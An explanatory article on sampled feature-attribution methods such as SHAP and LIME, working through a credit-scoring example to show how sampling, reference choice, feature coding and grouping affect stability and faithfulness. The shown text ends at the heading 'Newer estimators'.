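# Stability and faithfulness of sampled feature-attribution explanations

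## What a sampled feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input, or feature, of a predictive model contributed to one of the model's predictions. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's record (card balances, missed payments, length of credit history and so on) and returns a probability of default. An attribution method takes the model and one applicant and returns a number for each input. A large positive number means that the input raised the applicant's predicted risk. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on an input it shouldn't, and a lender can use them to choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant.

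Many popular methods estimate these numbers from random samples instead of computing them exactly, so two runs on the same applicant can return different lists. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using a public dataset of German loan applicants. A neural network confidently classed one applicant as a bad risk. One run of the explanation method ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while a second run on the same network and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three.

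Each run of a sampled feature-attribution method produces one draw from a distribution of possible explanations. Somebody has to turn such draws into a short list of features that an applicant or an auditor can rely on.

### Attributions and the reference

To measure a feature's contribution, an attribution method compares the applicant with a reference, which is the set of values, or the distribution of values, that replaces a feature when the method treats it as absent. The reference might be a typical approved applicant or a set of rows from the training data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods and find that most of them divide the same quantity in different ways. That quantity is the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference.

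An attribution describes the model, not the world. If high card balances raise an applicant's score, paying the cards down would not necessarily make that person more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey note that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which are true even less often.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known division rule in 1953, for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the features are the players. We start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in some order, recording how much the output changes each time. The change from switching a feature can depend on which features were switched before it, so we repeat this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, across all the orders.

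Let *N* be the full set of *d* features, and let *v(S)* be the model's output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. Then the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference on the right is the change that feature *i* causes when exactly the features in *S* have already switched. The fraction is the share of orders in which that happens. The features in *S* can switch in |*S*|! orders, and the features after *i* can switch in (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! orders.

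In any single order the steps lead all the way from the reference to the applicant, so they add up to the whole gap in output. Their averages must do the same:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* the applicant and *x'* the reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature terms, only the Shapley value combines local accuracy with two further properties. A feature that is missing from the input gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its attribution cannot fall. The theorem takes *v* as given, and *v* depends on the reference, so the theorem does not prove that SHAP gives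 the correct explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

### A four-factor example

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses a credit example small enough to work through by hand. The output is the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of default. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, which would raise an applicant's risk of default from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

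A factor is a group of related features that a lender reports as one reason. A refused applicant has four adverse factors: high utilisation (card balances close to the limit), a short credit history, delinquency (late payments) and many recent inquiries from other lenders. The reference is an approved applicant with none of these. Delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. High utilisation and short history together add 4, but either one alone adds nothing.

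Four factors can switch in 24 orders. Delinquency causes a step of 3 in all of them, so its Shapley value is 3, and by the same argument inquiries get 2.5. Utilisation causes a step of 4 if short history has already switched and 0 if it hasn't. History comes before utilisation in 12 of the 24 orders, so utilisation gets 2. The formula gives the same value, because the sets that contain history but not utilisation are history alone, history with delinquency, history with inquiries, and all three together. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which sum to one half, and half of 4 is 2. Short history also gets 2, by symmetry. The four values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 add up to 9.5, the full gap between the applicant and the reference.

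If the applicant's utilisation dropped to the reference level and nothing else changed, the log-odds would fall by 4, rather than the 2 attributed to utilisation, because the joint penalty would vanish altogether. Delinquency and inquiries have the two highest attributions, yet, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, correcting either utilisation or history would help this applicant more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries. The Shapley value divides the 9.5 among the four factors, and the factor with the largest share may not be the best one to change.

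### Why exact computation gives way to sampling

The example needs 16 model outputs, one for each combination of factors. Every extra feature doubles that number, so 20 features need about a million outputs and 50 need about 10¹⁵. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. When the reference is a distribution, even more model calls are needed because each *v(S)* is an average over many of them. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 loan applications with only ten features each, using up to 1,024 combinations and 100 reference rows per application. A single such run took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

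Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, for linear regression, decision trees and regression tree ensembles, Shapley values can be computed in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This result requires that absent features take their values from a reference independently of the features that are present. For neural networks, they prove that the problem is computationally hard even with a single fixed reference, which is the simplest version.

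Hardness results concern the worst case, so exact values may be easier to compute for a particular network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with tools built to prove safety properties of networks. Its algorithm divides the feature combinations into groups, computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a feature's step within each group, and keeps splitting groups until the limits are as close as the user wants. It handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, but its running time can still grow exponentially. Boetius and colleagues present the work as a first step, useful for now mainly to supply true values for testing estimators.

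So for most neural networks, people sample. The simplest scheme draws some orders at random and averages the steps. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

### LIME

A year before SHAP, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had proposed a different method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, for instance by switching random subsets of its components off, and records the model's output for each copy. It gives each copy a weight that falls with distance from the original. Then it fits a linear model *g* to the weighted results by minimising

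$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how local the fit is. The user also caps the number of features that may enter the linear model. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this regression returns Shapley values only under one weighting of the copies, with no penalty on the number of features. LIME's exponential weights are a rule of thumb and generally give different values. In the four-factor example, if each of the 16 combinations is used once and the squared distance is the number of factors switched off, the weighted fit gives delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5 at any width σ. Utilisation and history each get 4/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which varies with the width.

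| Factor | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is reset | Shapley value | LIME coefficient at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 | 3.93 |
| Short history | 4 | 2 | 3.93 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With a very wide kernel, the coefficient for utilisation is 2, the same as its Shapley value. At widths below about 0.95, the coefficient exceeds 3, and utilisation and history become the top two features. Neither result is an error, and neither involves randomness. A narrow kernel describes what happens when one feature of the applicant changes, while a wide one averages over the whole range between applicant and reference. The two settings therefore have different estimands, the exact quantities that a sampling method approximates. Two methods, or two settings of one method, can keep disagreeing even when neither has any sampling error.

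### Where the variation comes from

If the same method with the same settings gives different attributions, the difference comes from the explainer's random draws, the background sample, or the trained model.

The explainer's draws are the random orders of a Shapley estimator or the random perturbations of LIME. In the four-factor example, a single random order assigns the whole 4 to either utilisation or history. The average for either one over *M* orders has a standard deviation of 2/√*M*. With ten orders, there is a 34 per cent chance that utilisation or history comes out above 2.5 and pushes inquiries out of the top two. With a hundred orders, the chance is about 1 per cent. More computation alone can remove this kind of variation. The variation does not show in the total, because the attributions from every run add up to exactly 9.5 however the run splits the 4.

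How much the sampling matters depends on the model and the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded the top three features each time. On synthetic data with eight features, different runs picked different features. On a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, 50 runs consistently picked the same five features. On the synthetic data, LIME also tended to pick features that mattered across the whole dataset and miss those that mattered near the input. For one test point, sampling closer to the input recovered much of the local signal, whereas more runs at the original setting would only have confirmed the wrong features.

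The background sample is the finite set of rows that stands in for a reference distribution. The example so far has used a single reference applicant, so its results did not vary with the rows drawn. Suppose instead that the lender fills in absent factors from a population of other applicants, one in five of whom has a short history and none of whom has any of the other three problems. Utilisation gets the whole 4 against a row with a short history and 2 against any other row. Its average is 2.4, just under the 2.5 for inquiries. If the lender draws 100 rows at random, more than 25 of them have a short history in about 9 per cent of draws, and utilisation then overtakes inquiries. Sampling more random orders doesn't help, because it only makes the answer for those 100 rows more precise. With 1,000 rows, the reversal almost never happens. More computation can therefore remove this variation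 too, if it is used for more rows, but it doesn't determine which population the rows should come from.

Retraining the model can also change the attributions. Training involves random starting values and random shuffling of the data, so two runs can produce equally accurate models that weigh the features differently. If a second training run had put the joint penalty at 5.2 instead of 4, utilisation and history would each get 2.6 and would both outrank inquiries. Each set of attributions would be exactly right for its own model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that correlated features make this hard to avoid. In their example, a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and retraining it 20 times could rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. Rankings changed with retraining in 68 per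 cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their figures are based on a feature's average importance over many inputs, so they do not directly show how often the reasons for one person's refusal would change. More computation by the explainer cannot reduce this variation. One can train many models and average their attributions, but the average no longer describes the particular model that refused the applicant.

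Hwang and colleagues tried to compare the sources by changing one random seed at a time. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their smaller datasets (392 and 988 people), and rerunning the explainer caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000). That makes sense, since a small dataset constrains the model less. The software did not let them fix some of the explainer's internal randomness, so their comparison separates the effect of the model from that of the explainer, but not the effect of the background draw from that of the internal randomness.

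### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as a random seed. Papers use the word differently. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses "stability" for small changes to the input and "robustness" for changes to the model, the data or the algorithm's settings. Caraker and colleagues use "stability" to mean that a ranking persists after the model is retrained. A claim that an explanation is stable is therefore not very informative unless it specifies what changed.

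Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour on the input explained. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that only the complete model can be completely faithful. For much the same reason, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Shanklin and colleagues focus on a further difficulty, which is that a list of features doesn't specify how it should be interpreted. "Delinquency and inquiries" is accurate if it means the factors with the largest shares of the 9.5, but wrong if it means the factors whose correction would lower this applicant's score the most.

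Stability is much easier to get than faithfulness. An explainer that returns "high utilisation, short history" for every applicant is perfectly stable, because its output never changes with the seed, background sample or model. But for an applicant whose only problem is delinquency, the two factors it returns contributed nothing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation's sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input, and notes that a constant explanation trivially minimises this quantity. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a separate faithfulness condition to its list of reliability requirements, because a constant explanation would otherwise pass many of them.

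One popular way to steady SHAP is to replace the random background rows with a small set of cluster centres that summarise the training data. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs but also changed which features ranked highest. On a credit dataset with a decision tree as the model, they compared top-three lists with those from the full training data, and counted how often the two differed by more than a benchmark for random reshuffling. This happened in 89 per cent of comparisons with cluster centres and 6 per cent with ordinary random rows. Because the cluster centres define their own reference, this can be seen as a change of estimand instead of an error. Even so, someone who looked only at agreement between runs would have picked the method that was worse at approximating the full-data results.

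Two runs that use the same model, input and reference estimate the same quantity. If their results differ, at least one must be wrong, but matching results don't show that either is right, because both may be off by the same amount.

This reasoning fails once the input changes as well, because a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. Suppose the credit model counts utilisation as high at 80 per cent or above. Two applicants with short histories, one at 79 per cent and the other at 81, differ by 4 in log-odds, and their correct attributions for utilisation are 0 and 2. An explainer that smoothed over this difference would look more stable but misdescribe the model. Some smoothing does help, however. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input, and in most of their experiments the averaged explanations were less sensitive and more faithful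 than the originals.

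## Choosing the reference and the features before sampling

More sampling brings an estimate closer to its estimand, even when the estimand is the wrong quantity for the analyst's question. For a given model, the analyst fixes the estimand by choosing which output to explain, what reference to use, how to fill in absent features and what counts as a feature.

### The output to explain

A credit model's result can be log-odds, a probability, or a decision to approve or refuse, and each form has its own Shapley values. In the earlier example of the refused applicant with four adverse factors, suppose the reference applicant has a 1 per cent risk of default and the lender refuses anyone above 15 per cent.

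| Factor | Log-odds | Probability (percentage points) | Decision (refusal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 2 | 22.5 | 1/6 |
| Short history | 2 | 22.5 | 1/6 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 29.4 | 2/3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 23.9 | 0 |

Inquiries rank second on the first two scales but get an attribution of zero on the third, because adding them never turns an approval into a refusal, in whatever order the features are added. On their own they raise the risk to 11 per cent, which is below the cutoff. Delinquency alone crosses the cutoff, and so do utilisation and history together.

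All three columns are correct for their own output. On the log-odds scale, inquiries add 2.5 for every applicant. On the probability scale, they add 10 percentage points for an applicant with no other problem and 54 for one who is also delinquent. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the differences can be larger for a linear model, where a feature's attribution can change sign between outputs and the top feature for the probability may not be the top feature for the accept-or-reject decision.

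### One reference applicant or many

A single reference profile is easy to describe and needs only one model call for each combination of features, but a suitable one can be hard to find. An all-zeros profile might describe an applicant aged zero with no income. An average profile may be impossible too. If a dataset stores occupations as code numbers, for example, the average of several codes may not correspond to any occupation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

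The usual alternative is to average over many real rows, called the background. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the background, so changing the background changes both the total and how it is divided among the features. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) use simulated credit records to compare the same applicant with two backgrounds under the same model. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53 per cent. Delinquency made the largest contribution when the background was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When it was replaced with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like the applicant's own, and whose utilisation averaged 27 per cent, the largest contribution came from revolving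 credit (card balances, limits and utilisation).

*RelShap* (2026) states that choosing between the training rows and the full dataset as reference data has a negligible effect. It assumes that both have the same distribution, so they differ only in sampling error. The claim doesn't apply to samples from different populations, which estimate different quantities. Larger samples only make that difference clearer.

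With a background distribution, the scale used for averaging also matters. Suppose two equally likely ways of filling in the absent features give log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05, as Sudjianto and Burakov show.

### Filling in absent features

Suppose that the features in *S* are present and the rest are absent. One option is to copy the absent features from a random background row, whatever the applicant's other values are. The other is to draw them only from people who match the applicant on the features in *S*. These options give two different value functions:

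$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here *X* is a random row and *S̄* is the set of absent features. Many papers call the two versions interventional and observational. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent.

Marginal and conditional filling can give different attributions for the same prediction. In a small example, a model adds 4 to the log-odds if utilisation is high and ignores the card balance. Half the population has both a high utilisation and a high balance, and the other half has neither. The average addition is 2, so an applicant with both has a gap of 2 to explain. Marginal filling gives utilisation 2 and balance 0. Under conditional filling, knowing the balance is enough to infer the utilisation, so whichever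 feature switches first gets the whole 2. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1, although the model never uses the balance.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) frames the choice between marginal and conditional values as the question in its title. The argument for marginal values is that an explanation of a model should attribute nothing to an input the model doesn't use. The argument for conditional values is that marginal filling tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as the applicants in the example with high utilisation and a low balance. Training data places little constraint on the model's output for such applicants, so the attribution may depend on behaviour that no real applicant would encounter.

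Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two problems. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset the top ones to the population average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is close to automatic, however. In a linear model the marginal attribution of feature *i* is

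$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β*ᵢ* is the feature's coefficient and μ*ᵢ* its average, and this is exactly the amount that resetting the feature removes.

The second problem used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The fitted model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated cluster, often one that did not affect the response. Conditional values spread the credit across the cluster and recovered more of the 40 genes. The conditional ranking was more useful here because a researcher choosing genes for further tests cares about the biology and could have used many other models.

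Marginal values are better for explaining why a lender's model refused an applicant, because the question is about that particular model. Chen and colleagues also favour them for most explanations of models. In a health dataset, conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlated with inputs that the model did use. The same calculation could still be useful for showing whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

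Conditional values are also harder to estimate. Few rows match an applicant on ten features at once, so the analyst has to model how the features vary together. Sampling more orders won't correct errors in that model.

Users' preferences can't settle the choice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. No version reliably improved decision accuracy. Participants found attributions clearest when each absent feature's value was drawn independently from its own distribution, which produces even more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal filling. Conditional attributions raised participants' odds of reporting higher confidence by 58 per cent relative to no explanation, with no gain in accuracy.

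### How many background rows

The SHAP software's documentation suggests 100 random rows. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that some SHAP explainers automatically cut a larger dataset down to 100 rows.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 rows on a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable. One would expect a tenfold cut from ten times as many rows. They also ranked the variables by average importance over 13,476 patients and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. For the most important quarter, the average overlap rose from 0.90 to 0.94, where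 1 means the same variables every time. For the next quarter, it rose from 0.79 to 0.86. Rankings for a single patient may well vary more, because they aren't averaged over many patients.

Computation increases in proportion to the number of rows, and Yuan and colleagues did not find an optimal size. The size needed depends on how close the competing features' attributions are, so no single number could suit every case. In the earlier example with a population of other applicants, utilisation and inquiries were only 0.1 apart, so 100 rows sometimes put them in the wrong order. If the gap had been 1, 100 rows would have been plenty.

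### A background chosen to mislead

In that same population, utilisation got a larger attribution against rows with a short history than against the rest. A lender that wanted to make utilisation look less important could supply only rows without a short history, which would cut utilisation's attribution from 2.4 to 2. An auditor who checked the model's outputs for those rows would find nothing unusual, because every row in the population has the same output. Short history is the only adverse factor present, and on its own it adds nothing to the log-odds.

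Laberge and colleagues turned this weakness into a general attack on fairness audits. In their scenario, an auditor knows that a model gives two groups different average outputs and wants to measure how much of the difference comes from a sensitive feature such as gender. The auditor explains the model's outputs for members of one group against a background drawn from the other, so that the averaged attributions add up to the difference. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of each group.

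The company draws the first sample honestly. For each row *zⱼ* of the second group, it then computes Φ*ₛ*(*zⱼ*), the average attribution of the sensitive feature against that row alone, and chooses sampling weights ω*ⱼ* that minimise

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\,\mathcal{W}(\omega)$$

β is the sign of the honest attribution, 1 or −1, so the first term pulls a positive attribution down and a negative one up. The second term keeps the sample looking normal. 𝒲 is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the honest distribution of model outputs would have to shift to become the weighted one. A smaller λ gives a stronger attack with a higher risk of detection. The company tries many values of λ, runs the auditor's tests itself, and keeps the strongest attack that the tests would catch less than 10 per cent of the time.

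Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 rows. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90 per cent on two of the four datasets and about 50 per cent on the others. In one model of census incomes, gender moved from the most negative attribution to sixth place.

The auditor in these experiments had the model's outputs for everyone in both groups, and used two tests to compare them with the outputs for the supplied rows. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and a Wald test compares averages. The tests wrongly flagged honest samples no more than 5 per cent of the time. They reliably caught an older attack that relied on unrealistic, made-up rows, but consistently missed the new attack.

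Both tests use only outputs, but attributions depend on the inputs behind them. An auditor with access to the inputs could compare their distribution with that of the full data. Better still, the auditor could choose the row numbers at random after the company has committed to a fixed dataset, so that the company can't select the rows.

### Recoding a feature

Routine data preparation can unintentionally change the estimand. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studied one common step, replacing exact ages with age bands. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, froze the model, and then replaced each input age with the midpoint of its band. The study used three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal population. With three equal-width bands, every age under about 41 became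 29.2.

Patel explained the same 120 people under every coding, using LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled combinations of features. To measure sampling noise, Patel reran each method on the original ages with different random seeds. For KernelSHAP, the attribution of age typically changed by 0.00036 between reruns, on the probability scale. Using age bands changed it by 2.4 to 59 times as much. Rankings hardly changed. Their median rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.979, and the typical person kept the same top three features under every coding. LIME was about five times noisier relative to the total size of its attributions, and the bands changed its age attribution by more than this noise in only two of the six codings.

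The factor of 59 is large partly because the noise was so small. The shift itself was 0.0215, about two percentage points of probability. A reader who looked only at the top three features would have seen no change, although the figure for age was different. The shift was also hard to detect from the model's predictions. At most 5.8 per cent of people changed predicted class, but depending on the coding, 45 to 94 per cent kept their class and still had a shift larger than nearly all of the noise.

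Patel also proved that for KernelSHAP, putting the bands in front of the model has exactly the same effect as leaving the model unchanged and banding both the person's age and the background ages. The bands therefore changed both the input and the reference, so more sampling would have reduced the noise without removing the shift. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so its ratios may not carry over to others.

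### Grouping related features

Utilisation is the card balance divided by the credit limit. If an explainer switches one of these three fields without the others, it creates a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore group the three fields and switch them together, as one feature. This keeps the values within each group consistent, although combinations of different groups may still be implausible.

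In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) define the Shapley value of a group by replacing individual features with groups in the usual formula. They suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another. Grouping also reduces computation, since going from 50 features to 5 groups divides the number of terms in the formula by 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

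A group's value is generally not the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model adds 6 to the log-odds only if features A, B and C are all adverse. In any order, the feature that switches last gets credit for the whole 6. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of 2. If A and B are treated as one group, the group and C are each last in half of the orders, so each gets 3. The grouping lowers the combined value of A and B from 4 to 3 and raises C's from 2 to 3, although the model and the applicant are the same. A fourth feature worth 2.5 would rank above C before the grouping and below it afterwards.

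Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. Their proof covers conditional values, but for marginal values the first condition is enough, because each group's part of the output then doesn't depend on the other groups. The four-factor example meets this condition because utilisation and history interact only with each other, so as a group they get 4, the sum of their separate values. Grouping still changes the ranking, because the pair now comes ahead of delinquency, which gets 3. A lender that wants to report groups should define them before sampling and switch each one as a whole, because adding up the values of single features can give a different answer.

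## Estimating attributions by sampling and deciding when to stop

Once the analyst has fixed the output, the reference and the features, each attribution has a definite value. The analyst then chooses which model outputs to compute to approximate that value, and how many.

### Random orders

Permutation sampling averages each feature's steps over *M* random orders:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(v(P_{im} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_{im})\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

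Here *Pᵢₘ* is the set of features that come before feature *i* in order *m*, and σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of the feature's step across all possible orders. SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The analyst doesn't know σ*ᵢ* in advance but can estimate it from the recorded steps. Each order needs *d* − 1 new values of *v*, because every order starts at the reference and ends at the applicant. With a background of 100 rows, each value of *v* takes 100 model calls.

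In the four-factor example, utilisation's step is 0 or 4 with equal chance, so its standard deviation is 2 and the standard error is 2/√*M*. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a half-width of *h* requires

$$M = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_i}{h}\right)^2$$

A half-width of 0.1 requires about 1,540 orders. Four factors have only 24 possible orders, so sampling is unnecessary there, but a model with 50 features would need the same 1,540 if utilisation interacted only with history. Each order would then require 49 new values of *v*, or about 75,000 in total. With 100 background rows, that is 7.5 million model calls.

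A lender may not need that much precision. A half-width of 0.5, which takes only 62 orders, is roughly enough to rank utilisation (2) below inquiries (2.5). The gaps between features are unknown at the start, so software often samples until the standard errors are small enough. *permshap*, a function for the R statistics language, computes exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it samples until it reaches a set tolerance, and reports the standard errors.

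Stopping rules of this kind can fail early on. After four orders, there is a one in eight chance that utilisation's step was the same every time. The estimated standard error would then be zero, and a naive rule would stop with an estimate of 0 or 4. Requiring a minimum number of orders helps, but the minimum must be higher when many factors interact. If a penalty applies only when ten factors are all adverse, the factor that switches last gets the whole penalty, so each factor shows no effect in nine orders out of ten. After 20 orders, there is a 12 per cent chance that a given factor has shown no effect in any of them.

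### Pairing each order with its reverse

We can remove the sampling error from the four-factor example by following each random order with its reverse. History comes before utilisation in one of the two orders and after it in the other, so one of utilisation's steps is 4 and the other is 0. Their average is 2, which is utilisation's exact Shapley value. The same holds for history, and the steps for delinquency and inquiries never vary, so one pair of orders gives all four Shapley values.

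The SHAP documentation states that its permutation explainer works this way and is exact for interactions between at most two features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, found no published proof of this exactness and supplied one. In any single order, the effect of an interaction between two features goes entirely to whichever switches second, and in the reverse order it goes to the other. Each feature therefore gets half on average, which is also its share in the Shapley value.

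With three features, one order and its reverse no longer give the exact Shapley values. Suppose again that a model adds 6 to the log-odds only if A, B and C are all adverse, so that each has a Shapley value of 2. In the order A, B, C, the whole 6 goes to C, and in the reverse order it goes to A, so the averages for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 3. The middle feature gets nothing, and only more pairs can correct this. Pairing still halves the variance compared with the same number of independent orders, so a half-width of 0.1 takes about 1,540 orders instead of about 3,070.

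Mayer and Wüthrich show how large the remaining error can be, using a function of five features. The first two features interact only with each other, and the other three interact in a more complicated way. One pair of orders gave exact values for the first two features, but it gave 1.48 instead of 0.60 for the fourth and 0.34 instead of 0.78 for the fifth, which reversed their ranking.

The total for the last three features was nevertheless exact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if a model is a sum of functions that each use a separate group of features, any single order gives each group's total exactly. In the four-factor example, utilisation and history add up to 4 in every order. A lender that reports such groups as single factors therefore needs far less sampling than one that reports their members separately.

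### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's regression finds the additive function of the features that best matches the model's outputs, by minimising

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum covers every subset except the empty one and the full one, and the attributions must add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference. With all these subsets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The sampling version draws *M* subsets with probabilities proportional to *w(S)* and fits the same regression to them without weights. In the four-factor example, the probability is 1/11 for each subset of one or three factors and 1/22 for each subset of two. Each draw needs only one new value of *v*, which helps estimate every attribution.

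Mayer and Wüthrich derive the estimator's distribution for large samples. Because the weights depend only on the size of a subset, their matrix formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) \approx \frac{1}{c\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[r(S)^2\left(z_i - \tfrac{|S|}{d}\right)^2\right]}$$

where *r(S)* is the gap between the model's output and the additive fit, *zᵢ* is 1 if the subset contains feature *i* and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the probability that a drawn subset contains one given feature but not another. In practice the analyst estimates the residuals from the same draws. In one four-feature test by Mayer and Wüthrich, the formula was already accurate with 256 draws.

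The error therefore depends on how far the model is from additive. In the four-factor example, the additive fit is off by 2 whenever a subset contains exactly one of utilisation and history. The resulting standard error is 2.92/√*M* for utilisation and 1.91/√*M* for delinquency, even though delinquency adds 3 in every combination and sampling random orders recovers it exactly. Delinquency has this error because the regression spreads the misfit from one interaction over all the factors.

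Pairing also works for the regression. If each subset comes with its complement (the features it leaves out), the regression is exact for interactions between two features, provided the subsets differ enough to determine all the coefficients. The subsets visited by an order are the complements of those visited by its reverse, so both paired methods can use the same six outputs. The table counts every draw as a new output, as it usually would be with many features, and omits the outputs for the reference and the full applicant. The table also includes LIME with a very wide kernel, which gives utilisation the same coefficient of 2 in this example.

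| Method | New outputs per draw | Standard error for utilisation | Outputs for a half-width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 3 | 2/√*M* | about 4,610 |
| Orders with their reverses | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 2.92/√*M* | about 3,290 |
| KernelSHAP with complements | 2 | 0 after three suitable pairs | 6 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 1 | 2/√*M* | about 1,540 |

Neither paired method is always better. In a ten-feature test with many higher-order interactions, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave more accurate values than a pair of subsets but needed ten times as many model outputs. For the same number of outputs, KernelSHAP, which samples subsets, was more accurate.

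*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds confidence intervals for individual attributions and a way to choose the number of samples automatically. *SHAP@k* (2023) instead deals with identifying the top-k set, which needs its own test.

### Newer estimators

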